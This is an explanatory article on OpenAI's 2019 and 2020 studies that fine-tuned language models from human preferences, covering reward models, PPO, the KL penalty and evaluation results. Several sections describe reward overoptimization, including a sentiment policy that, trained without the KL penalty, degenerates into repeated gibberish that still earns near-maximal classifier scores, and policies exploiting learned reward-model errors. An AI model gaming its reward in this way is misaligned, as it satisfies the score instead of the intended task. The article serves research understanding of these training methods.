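# OpenAI's first experiments in fine-tuning language models from human preferences, 2019 and 2020

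## The two studies and the training loop they share

In September 2019 and September 2020, the American artificial intelligence company OpenAI published two studies in which it trained language models using people's choices between machine-written texts. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far. It produces new text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained such a model to continue fiction in a chosen style and to summarize news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarizing Reddit posts, with larger models and a different schedule for asking people. Six of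 the first paper's eight authors also co-wrote the second.

Researchers now call the technique reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score, and is adjusted so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In both studies, the score comes from a second network trained to predict which text a person would choose. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction of the 2020 summarization work, calls that work seminal.

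### The shortcomings of imitation and ROUGE

Engineers usually adapt a language model to a task in two stages. They pretrain it to predict the next token in a large body of text, then fine-tune it, again by prediction, on examples of the task that people have written. For summarization, each example pairs an article with a reference summary, the human-written summary in the dataset. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model assigns to the reference summaries.

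Stiennon and colleagues give several reasons why training a model to assign higher probability to reference summaries does not necessarily make its own summaries better. The training objective doesn't distinguish grave errors from trivial ones, so a made-up fact may be penalized no more than the wrong choice between two synonyms. The model also has to spread its probability over all the human examples, including the careless ones. And it trains on text that people wrote but, in use, continues its own text, so an early mistake can leave it with a partial summary unlike anything in the training data. In its post on the 2020 study, OpenAI says more generally that it wants high-quality answers from its models, which is a different goal from imitating humans.

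An alternative is to score whole summaries and train for a high score. Most researchers who did this used ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a family of measures that Lin (2004) introduced. A ROUGE measure counts the words, or the runs of consecutive words (n-grams), that a summary shares with a human-written one. This takes little compute and needs no human reader, but a false summary can score well. If the reference summary of a boxing story reads "Pacquiao has promised to be on time", the false summary "Mayweather has promised to be on time" shares six of its seven words and five of its six two-word runs.

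The mix-up of the two boxers comes from a real summary in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), which also measures how far ROUGE departs from human judgment. The study used an existing set of 500 news articles, each with one reference summary and four machine summaries. Five crowd workers had rated the quality of every summary. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the ROUGE variant. Only about 40% of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were also good by the human ratings. Averaged over many articles, ROUGE does rank whole summarization systems reliably, which is why it had worked well enough as the field's measure. But reinforcement learning depends on the score of each single summary, and ROUGE is a poor measure at that level.

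### Learning a reward from people

When only people can judge the result, the obvious reward is their judgment, but a model in training produces far more outputs than anyone can read. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already found a way around this for Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They hid the game score and any other programmed reward from the learning program. A person watched two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one.

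Three processes ran at the same time. The policy (the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions) acted and adjusted itself to earn higher predicted reward. The person compared pairs of clips of its behavior. A neural network, retrained on all the comparisons so far, predicted the reward. Christiano and colleagues related predicted rewards to the person's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model for paired comparisons. Just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other, the difference between two clips' predicted rewards gives the chance that a person prefers one to the other.

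With 700 human comparisons, the policy did nearly as well on most of the eight robot tasks as it did with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. A more telling demonstration used a task that had no reward function. A simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the authors made in under an hour. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the policy did.

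Christiano and colleagues ran a side experiment that bears directly on the language studies. When they collected all comparisons at the start of training, the predicted reward captured only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical volleys. They concluded that feedback has to be collected during training. Ziegler and colleagues also expected to need feedback during training, so they required very fast turnaround on labels, even in experiments where all the labels were collected beforehand. They got the labels through the company Scale AI, which ran the quality control.

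In the same month as the first OpenAI study, Böhm and colleagues applied a learned reward to news summaries. They used 2,500 human-rated summaries to train a small network, on top of the pretrained language model BERT, to score a summary given only the article. The network's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with human ratings, compared with less than 0.3 for ROUGE. Training the network to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating worked slightly better than training it to predict the rating itself.

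They then used the network as the reward for two summarization systems. One of these picks sentences from the article and rephrases them. When it was trained on the learned reward instead of ROUGE, its ROUGE score fell, but its average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 on a three-point scale. The test was small, with 20 articles and three raters, but the difference was statistically significant. Reinforcement learning trained only the sentence selection, and a separately trained component did the rephrasing. Ziegler and colleagues describe the work as concurrent with theirs and say it studied news summaries more closely. In their own work, they aimed to cover several tasks, use more human data, and train an entire large language model with reinforcement learning.

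### Sampling and comparing

Both OpenAI studies use the same training loop, which starts from an initial model, written as ρ in the 2019 paper. The 2019 study started from GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, using the version with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). For the fiction tasks, the group first fine-tuned it on a collection of books. The 2020 study started from a newer model that had already learned to imitate reference summaries.

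*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's post on the first study, describes every task as text completion, where the model is given some text x and has to produce the text y that should follow. For a story, the prompt x is an excerpt. For a summary, it is the article or post followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which Reddit users put before short summaries of their own posts. In the first round of the 2019 study, the initial model wrote four different continuations of each prompt.

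A labeler, a person paid to compare outputs, then picked the best of the four texts. Ziegler and colleagues showed four at a time because reading the prompt takes most of the effort, so judging four texts takes little more work than judging two. A choice among four also gives more information than a choice between two, because it shows that the labeler preferred one text to three others, although it doesn't rank those three.

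An earlier version of the 2019 setup asked labelers to grade texts from 1 to 10. A grade in principle holds more information than a choice, but two careful labelers could rank texts identically and still use different parts of the scale, so their grades had to be adjusted before they could be combined. Grades also tended to cluster on a few values such as 7 and 8, so a careless labeler who always answered in that range could slip past quality control. And as the policy changed, labelers got used to its new outputs and shifted their standards. Tests on artificial tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful to the reward model, and the group dropped the grades. Christiano and colleagues had made the same choice two years earlier because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

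### Fitting the reward model

The reward model, written r, is a network that takes a prompt and a text and returns one number, the text's predicted quality. Judging text requires an understanding of language, so Ziegler and colleagues built the reward model from a copy of the initial model. A language model converts its input into a list of numbers (1,280 in this version of GPT-2) and uses them to compute the probabilities of the next token. The reward model replaces that last computation with a linear head, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The head's weights start at random, and training on the labelers' choices adjusts them together with the rest of the copy.

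The training rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices. If the labeler sees options y₀ to y₃, the probability that option b wins is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

This function is the softmax. It turns any four scores into positive numbers that add up to one, with the largest share for the highest score. With two options in place of four it becomes the Bradley–Terry formula of Christiano and colleagues, and the 2020 study went back to that two-way form. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice, averaged over the dataset S of human choices:

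$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\log P(b)\right]$$

Equation 1 of the 2019 paper is missing a minus sign. Minimizing it as printed would train the reward model to give the labelers' favorites the lowest scores. This is surely a misprint, since the corresponding formulas in the 2017 and 2020 papers include the sign.

Suppose the reward model scores four continuations at 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The exponentials of these scores are about 2.72, 1.65, 1.00 and 0.61, which add up to 5.97. The first option gets a probability of 2.72 / 5.97, or about 0.46, and the others get 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10. The loss is 0.79 if the labeler picks the first option and 2.29 if the labeler picks the last. A model that gave each option a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of 1.39 in either case. After each example, training raises the score of the option the labeler chose and lowers the other three. It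 lowers a rejected option's score more if the model gave that option a higher probability.

The 2017 version of this loss assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so that a single mistake on an easy pair would not distort the scores too much. The 2019 formula omits this assumption.

Ziegler and colleagues made only one pass through the labels, in batches of 8 for the style tasks and 32 for summarization. One pass over 5,000 labels in batches of 8 is 625 updates, which is very little training for a network of this size. More passes would have risked overfitting, where a network memorizes its training examples and judges new ones less accurately.

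The last step is to normalize the reward. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to all four scores in the example would leave every probability unchanged. Human choices therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale. Ziegler and colleagues set it by shifting and rescaling the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over texts that the initial model writes for prompts from the dataset. A score of 2 then means two standard deviations above the initial model's average. Rescaling changes the probabilities that the softmax would give, but the next stage uses only the scores, which must be on a consistent scale. In some experiments the group retrained the reward model many times during a run. Without a common scale, each new version could have changed how much the reward counted against the KL penalty, the term that keeps the policy near the initial model.

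The group also tried using one network as both reward model and policy. This would have saved computation, and they hoped that learning to generate text would help the network evaluate it. The attempt failed because there were at most 60,000 labels for training the reward model, compared with 2 million training texts for the policy. Keeping the two in step required many passes over the labels, which led to overfitting. The group kept the reward model and policy as separate networks, both initialized from the same language model.

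### Training the policy with PPO

The policy, written π, is the language model that reinforcement learning trains, and it too starts as a copy of the initial model. Each episode has one prompt, one text that the policy generates, and one reward. The reward model scores the finished text as a whole rather than each token, and the reward is this score minus the KL penalty.

Both studies update the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. Throughout training, the algorithm maintains an estimate of the reward the policy can expect. PPO raises the probability of a text's tokens when the text scores above this estimate and lowers it when the text scores below. If the estimate for some article is 0.2 and the policy's summary earns 1.1, that summary and others like it become somewhat more likely. PPO also removes the incentive to change a probability by much in any one update, so a batch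 of scores that are high by chance cannot push the model far in the wrong direction. It becomes clear only gradually which words earned the reward, as the same phrases appear in many texts with high or low scores.

Each 2019 run used 2 million episodes, in batches of 1,024 for the style tasks and 512 for summarization, and PPO made four passes over each batch. A style run with 5,000 human choices therefore trained on 400 texts for every human choice, and the reward model scored each text. Stiennon and colleagues used 1 million episodes in 2020.

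The loop is simple to describe but harder to get working. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists more than 20 details from reproducing the 2020 pipeline and warns that such details can determine whether training stays stable.

### When to ask people again

After one round, the reward model has learned only from comparisons of the initial model's outputs. As training moves the policy away from those outputs, the reward model scores kinds of text that no labeler has compared. More labels on the policy's newer outputs can correct this.

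The 2019 study tried two labeling schedules. In one-time labeling, people label outputs of the initial model only before training begins. In live labeling, they label the current policy's outputs while it trains, and the reward model is retrained during the run. The 2020 study used batched labeling, in which large rounds of labeling alternate with training runs that keep the reward model fixed. Both papers use the word "offline", but it refers to one-time labeling in the 2019 paper and batched labeling in the 2020 paper.

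| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2019 | September 2020 |
| Model size (parameters) | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Tasks | Continue fiction with positive sentiment or vivid description; summarize CNN/Daily Mail news articles and Reddit posts | Summarize Reddit posts |
| Human labels | Main models: 5,000 four-way choices per style task, 60,000 per summarization dataset | 64,832 two-way comparisons |
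| Timing of labeling | One-time and live | Batched |

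## Positive text with a simulated labeler, and the KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues began with a task whose true reward they knew, using a classifier in place of human labelers. When people do the judging, nobody can write down the true reward function, so a disappointing result could come from a poor reward model or from poor training of the policy. They then asked how many comparisons the method needs to match a policy trained directly on the classifier's scores.

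### A classifier as the labeler

The simulated labeler is a small network that the group trained on Amazon product reviews, half of them positive and half negative. It estimates the probability p that a given text is a positive review. The true reward in this experiment, written r_s, is the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The reward is 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.2 at p = 0.9, and about 4.6 at p = 0.99.

The policy was a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that had already learned to continue text from the BookCorpus collection of books. Each prompt was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, to which the policy added 24 more, roughly a sentence or two. The group sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability from rare tokens to likely ones, and treated the model at this temperature as the initial model ρ.

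For each label, the classifier picked the continuation with the highest r_s. The reward model was trained only on these picks, not the scores. In one set of runs, PPO used r_s itself as the reward in every episode. In the others, it used the predictions of a reward model trained on a limited number of picks. All runs targeted a KL divergence of 8 nats from the initial model, with five random seeds for each setting.

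With 20,000 to 60,000 picks, the policy reached nearly the same r_s as it did with direct access to that reward. A run had 2 million episodes, so there were one to three picks for every 100 texts the policy wrote. Early in training, the policy sometimes improved faster with the learned reward than with the true one. Christiano and colleagues had also seen this.

The result shows that the loop can recover a known reward from choices alone. It is weaker evidence about human labelers, because the classifier never contradicts itself or changes its standards. The 20,000 picks are also not an estimate of how many human labels a style task needs, because matching direct access to a score is a different test from writing continuations that people prefer. For the second test, 5,000 human choices were enough.

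### The penalty's formula and purposes

A policy that trains on r_s alone has no reason to write English. Ziegler and colleagues gave it one by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \underbrace{\beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}}_{\text{KL penalty}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the policy π writes the text y after the prompt x, divided by the probability that the initial model ρ does. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. If the policy has become three times as likely as the initial model to write a sentence, the log ratio is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, so with β = 0.15 the sentence's reward falls by about 0.16. A sentence that the policy has become less likely to write gets a small bonus instead. The average log ratio over the policy's own texts is the KL divergence KL(π, ρ), which is zero when the two models are identical and positive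 otherwise.

If the policy always wrote the same text, and the initial model would write that text once in N attempts, the KL divergence would be log N nats. At 6 nats, the initial model would write the text about once in 400 attempts, and at 10 nats, about once in 22,000.

PPO limits only how much the model can change in a single update, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty measures divergence from the initial model, however many updates have passed.

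Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for spreading its probability over many texts instead of repeating one. It keeps the policy close to the kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, it is also part of the task itself, because the labelers judged only how positive or descriptive a continuation was, and the group relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

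The formula shows where these effects come from. The penalty splits into two terms:

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} = -\beta \log \pi(y|x) + \beta \log \rho(y|x)$$

The term with π is the entropy bonus, because it gives a higher reward to texts that are less likely under the policy. The term with ρ rewards texts that are likely under the initial model, and only this term favors ordinary English.

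### Earlier uses in music and dialog

Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty to two earlier papers. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues wanted to improve networks that had learned to write melodies by predicting the next note, but whose melodies wandered and repeated notes too often. The group wrote rules of music theory into a reward, but knew these rules could not capture everything that makes a melody pleasant. Earlier researchers had used a pretrained network only as a starting point, so reinforcement learning could overwrite what it had learned. Jaques and colleagues also kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and penalized the new one for diverging from it.

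Their objective was the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence. Multiplying by c gives the objective Ziegler and colleagues used, with c in place of β. The mathematics came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a given behavior.

*Sequence Tutor* also has a simpler variant, which adds the fixed network's log probability to the reward but leaves out the entropy term. The best policy in that variant is deterministic and always chooses the single best next note. With the full KL divergence, the best policy keeps some randomness, so it can produce more than one melody. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing than those of the pretrained network. The method also produced a higher share of valid molecules in a second application, generating descriptions of drug-like molecules.

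*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) extended the KL penalty to dialog models, with rewards based on human reactions. People chatted with more than 40 dialog models over several months. The rewards were computed from features of the chats, such as the sentiment of a person's replies and the length of the conversation, so nobody had to label anything. The new model then learned from this fixed set of chats, without talking to anyone during training.

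That arrangement creates a problem similar to the one Ziegler and colleagues had with their reward model. Reward estimates are noisy for replies that rarely occur in the data, and a learner that maximizes the estimate will drift toward replies whose value it has overestimated. It cannot correct these errors by trying the replies out. The penalty favors replies to which the pretrained model gives high probability, which the data are also likely to cover. The entropy part counteracts the known tendency of dialog models to collapse into a few dull replies.

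Both papers used recurrent networks, an older design than GPT-2's. Ziegler and colleagues described their contribution as combining large pretrained language models and the KL penalty with a reward learned from human comparisons.

### Training without the penalty

To show what the penalty prevents, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy for positive sentiment without it. They printed two continuations for each of three prompts. One prompt is about a woman's love for a man, and another is about whether someone was aboard an aircraft that exploded. All six continuations are the same: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such texts an average score of about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% predicted probability of being positive.

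A second policy had an entropy bonus but no KL penalty. Its continuations vary a little but are no more readable, and all six contain the words "Love this ride instantly". The average score was again about +8.0. This is because the entropy bonus has the π term from the split above but not the ρ term, so it rewards variety whether or not the text is English.

The classifier's score is the true reward in this experiment, so the gibberish samples really did earn a high reward and did not exploit a reward model's errors. The reward was incomplete because it measured sentiment and did not require a sensible continuation of the story. The samples are therefore good evidence that the KL penalty was part of the task definition. They are less direct evidence that it protects against errors in a reward model that has learned from people, which is the usual argument for the penalty. The 2020 study has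 better data on that question.

### The best possible policy

For a known reward and a fixed β, mathematics gives the policy that earns the highest average R. It is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To build this policy, one takes the initial model's probability for each text, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models after pretraining, calls the result the "reward-tilted reference".

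The proof takes three steps. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Putting this into the formula for R makes ρ cancel:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x)}$$

Averaging over the texts that π writes then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{opt}})$$

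The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative. The average is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π_opt.

Take a prompt with just two possible continuations. The initial model writes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The first has a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The factors are e⁰ = 1 and e² ≈ 7.39, so the products are 0.9 and 0.739, which add up to 1.639. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The KL divergence is

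$$0.55 \log\frac{0.55}{0.9} + 0.45 \log\frac{0.45}{0.1} \approx 0.41 \text{ nats}$$

The average reward rises from 0.10 to 0.45. Subtracting the penalty, which is half the KL divergence of 0.41 nats, leaves about 0.25. A policy that always wrote the second continuation would get the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence would be log 10, or 2.3 nats. The penalty of 1.15 would reduce its total to −0.15, below the untrained policy's 0.10. The best policy depends heavily on β. At β = 2, it writes the second continuation only about 15% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it does so more than 99.9% of the time.

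The factor multiplies the initial model's probability, so the best policy gives zero probability to any text that has zero probability under ρ, whatever its reward. Reinforcement learning with this penalty can still make rare texts common.

Ziegler and colleagues used the formula to check how well PPO was doing. They could not list every possible 24-token continuation, so they drew many continuations from the initial model and weighted each by e^(r_s/β). In the two-text case, 1,000 samples would contain about 900 copies of the first text, each with weight 1, and 100 of the second, each with weight 7.39, which again gives the second text 45% of the total weight.

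"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" compares the reward its policies earned with the estimated best reward at a range of KL values. After the usual 2 million episodes, the policies fell well short of the optimum at the same KL divergence. Much longer training mostly closed the gap. The main runs therefore stopped while PPO could still improve the policies, so a modest result at a given KL value may reflect short training as much as a weakness in the reward.

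The estimate works only near the initial model. A policy 20 nats away can favor texts that the initial model generates once in nearly 500 million attempts, too rarely to appear in a sample of any practical size. The policies kept getting higher rewards at these larger distances, though their text became less natural, but the group had no optimum to compare them with.

### Adjusting β during a run

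Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. Such runs are hard to compare because a policy with a higher KL generally gets more reward. In some experiments, they therefore set a target KL and used a controller to adjust β until the policy reached it.

After each round of training, the controller computes the relative error e between the measured KL divergence and the target. It limits the error to the range from −0.2 to 0.2 and then changes β in proportion:

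$$e = \frac{\text{measured KL}}{\text{target KL}} - 1$$

$$\text{new } \beta = (1 + 0.1\,e) \times \text{old } \beta$$

Suppose the target is 10 nats and the measured value is 12. The relative error is 2 / 10 = 0.2, exactly at the limit. The controller multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02, so the penalty becomes 2% stronger. At 9 nats the error would be −0.1, and β would fall by 1%. At 30 nats the error would be capped at 0.2, and β would again rise by 2%. A single odd measurement therefore can't change β much, but a lasting deviation can, since 35 increases of 2% double it.

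The group aimed for a KL divergence of 10 nats when people judged text for sentiment and 6 nats when they judged it for descriptiveness. For summaries, they kept β constant at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Lambert traces the idea of adjusting β to the original 2017 PPO paper, which described a version of the algorithm that doubled or halved the KL penalty coefficient to keep the divergence near a target.

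Some libraries still include the controller. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library documents one and refers readers to the 2019 paper, and verl, a library for training language models, offers both an adaptive and a fixed coefficient. But Lambert notes that TRL, another widely used library, has deleted its version, and that practitioners have generally gone back to a small constant β or to none.

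### Charging the penalty token by token

The formula for R applies the KL penalty to a text as a whole, but the released code splits it across the tokens. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and von Werra, 2023) examines that code and reproduces the learning curves of the style tasks. A later paper with a similar title, which has "N+" instead of "N", reproduces the 2020 study.

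The penalty can be split across tokens because a language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log ratio for the text is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. The code multiplies each token's log ratio by β and subtracts the result from the reward at that token. It adds the reward model's score only at the last token.

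Huang, Liu and von Werra give an example in which the prompt is "usually" and the continuation is a comma followed by "he would". After one update, the log ratios for the three tokens are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. The policy has become less likely to write the comma and "he", and more likely to write "would". If the reward model's score is 0.4 and β is 0.15, the three tokens receive rewards of about 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30. These add up to 0.36, which is the score minus 0.15 times the total log ratio of 0.26. (The example as printed adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, contrary to the formula in the paper.)

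The total is the same as before because the code doesn't discount later rewards. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states the general rule that, without discounting, a penalty at every step equals a penalty on the whole sequence. Applying the penalty at each token does change how quickly PPO can learn from it, because it identifies which token was unusual. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a penalty on every token and a score at the end as the usual arrangement.

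Huang, Liu and von Werra also found in an informal test that if the code ignores the sampling temperature when it computes log probabilities, the KL divergence rises faster than expected and performance gets worse.

### Errors in estimating the penalty's gradient

In 2019 the KL penalty was part of the reward. Many later programs put it directly in the policy's loss instead. Several researchers examined this practice in 2025, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that it often does not have the intended effect.

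The difficulty lies in computing the gradient, which training uses to update the network's parameters. Changing the parameters affects the KL divergence by changing both the log ratio of each text and how often the policy generates that text. A program that samples some texts, averages their log ratios and differentiates the average captures only the change in the log ratios.

For the plain log ratio, that part is zero on average. In the two-text case, suppose the policy writes the second text with probability 0.45, and this probability increases very slightly. The log ratio of the second text grows at a rate of 1 / 0.45, and that of the first falls at a rate of 1 / 0.55. Weighted by how often each text occurs, the changes are +1 and −1, which cancel. The intended penalty therefore adds only random noise to training. In a small artificial test by Tang and Munos, the KL divergence rose over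 time under this penalty.

A popular alternative adds a correction to the log ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} + \frac{\rho(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$$

This estimate of the divergence is correct on average and usually less noisy. It appears in published descriptions of GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Differentiating it does restrain the policy, but gives the gradient of KL(ρ, π), the divergence with the two models swapped. The swapped penalty has a different best policy. In the two-text case with β = 0.5, that policy's probabilities are about 0.41 and 0.59 instead of 0.55 and 0.45.

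Tang and Munos call this a bug rather than a design choice. How much it matters depends on how far the policy moves. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a weak penalty, and the model moved little from its initial state. The corrected estimate and a proper gradient gave similar results, while the plain log ratio in the loss produced the least reward for a given KL divergence. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which requires a large change. The proper gradient steadily reduced the divergence in this experiment, while the popular alternative made little progress.

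They also describe an error specific to text. A token influences which tokens can follow it, and therefore the later penalties, but a loss that treats each token separately misses this effect.

Tang and Munos list the 2019 release among the programs that differentiate an estimate of the divergence. That seems to be a mistake, since the walk-through by Huang, Liu and von Werra shows the penalty in the reward. PPO then treats the penalty like any other reward, so it makes texts with a high penalty less likely and takes into account the penalties that follow each token. In principle, this older arrangement avoids both problems.

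To reduce noise, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate of the gradient that averages over all possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the one the policy sampled. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that the early RLHF studies varied the strength of the penalty, but that nobody had systematically compared how different estimators affect the trained model.

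### Recipes that shrink or drop the penalty

Other researchers removed the penalty instead of correcting it. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training method for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The objective has no KL term. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to reason at great length, follows DAPO in omitting the term, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm.

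*A Comedy of Estimators* reports an argument that dropping the KL penalty lets a model explore more widely and saves memory. The penalty takes extra memory because it requires a second model, the unchanged initial one, to compute the probability of every token. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recent Kimi models also train without it.

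Lambert's more basic argument is that rewards from an answer checker are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, the model earns a reward only when its final answer matches the correct one exactly, so a string of positive adverbs would earn nothing. Lambert shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained without any penalty for about a million episodes. Its reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, which he describes as healthy. This result contrasts clearly with the 2019 gibberish, but the tasks differ so much that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

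There is also evidence on the other side. In 2026, Lambert and his colleagues tested the penalty on TMax, a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal. Some of their runs collapsed during training. A small penalty made the collapse less severe but also lowered the reward, and they set β to zero in the final version.

They attribute much of the instability to another kind of drift. In long, multi-step tasks, the copy of the model that produces the texts can differ from the copy being trained. A penalty for drifting from the initial model doesn't address this difference. Newer methods compare the two copies and ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between them.

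The case for the penalty is stronger when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. A policy that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors, which is the reason both Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* give for the penalty.

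## Sentiment and description judged by people

After the test with a classifier, Ziegler and colleagues ran the same loop with people as the judges. Labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation of a passage of fiction in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" one in the other. The policy was now the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Excerpts and continuations were the same lengths as before, and the KL targets were 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness.

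### Instructions to the labelers

For sentiment, labelers had to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood the events implied. They had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if it expressed a positive attitude. For descriptiveness, they judged how many physical details a continuation contained and how vivid they were. Abstract facts didn't count. The best continuations would give a strong sense of how the scene looked, sounded or smelled.

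These instructions were short, so labelers also learned from about 50 comparisons that the authors had labeled. Scale AI first taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions with the real ones and dropped freelancers who did badly on them.

People still disagreed often. Two labelers picked the same one of four sentiment continuations 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. An author and a labeler agreed 44% of the time, and two authors agreed 62% of the time. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% for authors and labelers, but that seems to be the rate between two labelers. Some disagreement was unavoidable because all four texts came from the same model and could be almost equally happy.

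### Cutting the text at a period

A model that always writes 24 tokens will usually stop mid-sentence, and fragments are awkward to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose excerpts that started and ended at a period. For the texts shown to labelers, they kept sampling until a continuation had a period between its 16th and 24th tokens, then cut it at that period.

During reinforcement learning, the researchers did not resample. A continuation without a period in that range got a fixed reward of −1 in place of the reward model's score. They had normalized the scores, so −1 was one standard deviation below the initial model's average. The rule therefore lowered the reward only for texts that would have scored above −1, and raised it for texts that would have scored below that.

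The paper calls the rule a crude approximation of the end of a sentence. It would accept the period after "Mr.", for example. But the rule was easy to build into the training loop, and the researchers needed it only to make the labelers' task somewhat easier.

### How often people preferred the trained policy

To compare two models, the group took 1,024 excerpts from the test portion of BookCorpus and had each model write two continuations per excerpt. Three labelers each saw the four continuations in random order and picked the best, which counted as a vote for the model that wrote it. The model with at least two votes won the excerpt. Two equally good models would each win about half the excerpts.

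The table shows how often the policy trained on 5,000 one-time labels won.

| Opponent | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 88% | 86% |
| Policy trained with the review classifier | 77% | – |
| Policy trained on 20,000 one-time labels | 48% | 47% |
| Policy trained on 5,000 live labels | 50% | 48% |

The paper's introduction gives a single figure of 86% for the style tasks next to the 77% for sentiment, so a reader could easily take both as sentiment results. The paper's full table and OpenAI's post both give 88% for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

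Majority voting makes such margins look larger. If the three votes on each excerpt were independent, a win rate of 88% would mean that a single labeler preferred the trained policy's text about 78% of the time, which is still a large advantage over the initial model.

The comparisons with the other human-trained policies were close to ties. With 1,024 excerpts, a difference of two or three points from 50% can easily be chance. Ziegler and colleagues drew no error bars because they expected most of the variation to come from differences between training runs, which they had not estimated. They saw a sign of this variation when a descriptiveness policy trained on 2,500 labels performed poorly, which they attributed to randomness in reinforcement learning. The results therefore support the claim that 5,000 labels were roughly as good as 20,000, but don't establish which was slightly better.

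The judges in these comparisons came from the same pool of workers whose choices had trained the policy. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". Such an evaluation can show that the policy learned what these labelers choose, but not that their choices capture what the researchers wanted. They included random samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

### What the policies wrote

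In one excerpt, a woman named Pearl and two companions enter a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. One continuation from the initial model contains only "Hello, can I help you?" and a reply. In a continuation from the human-trained policy, the constable "smiled as he saw them, obviously pleased to see them".

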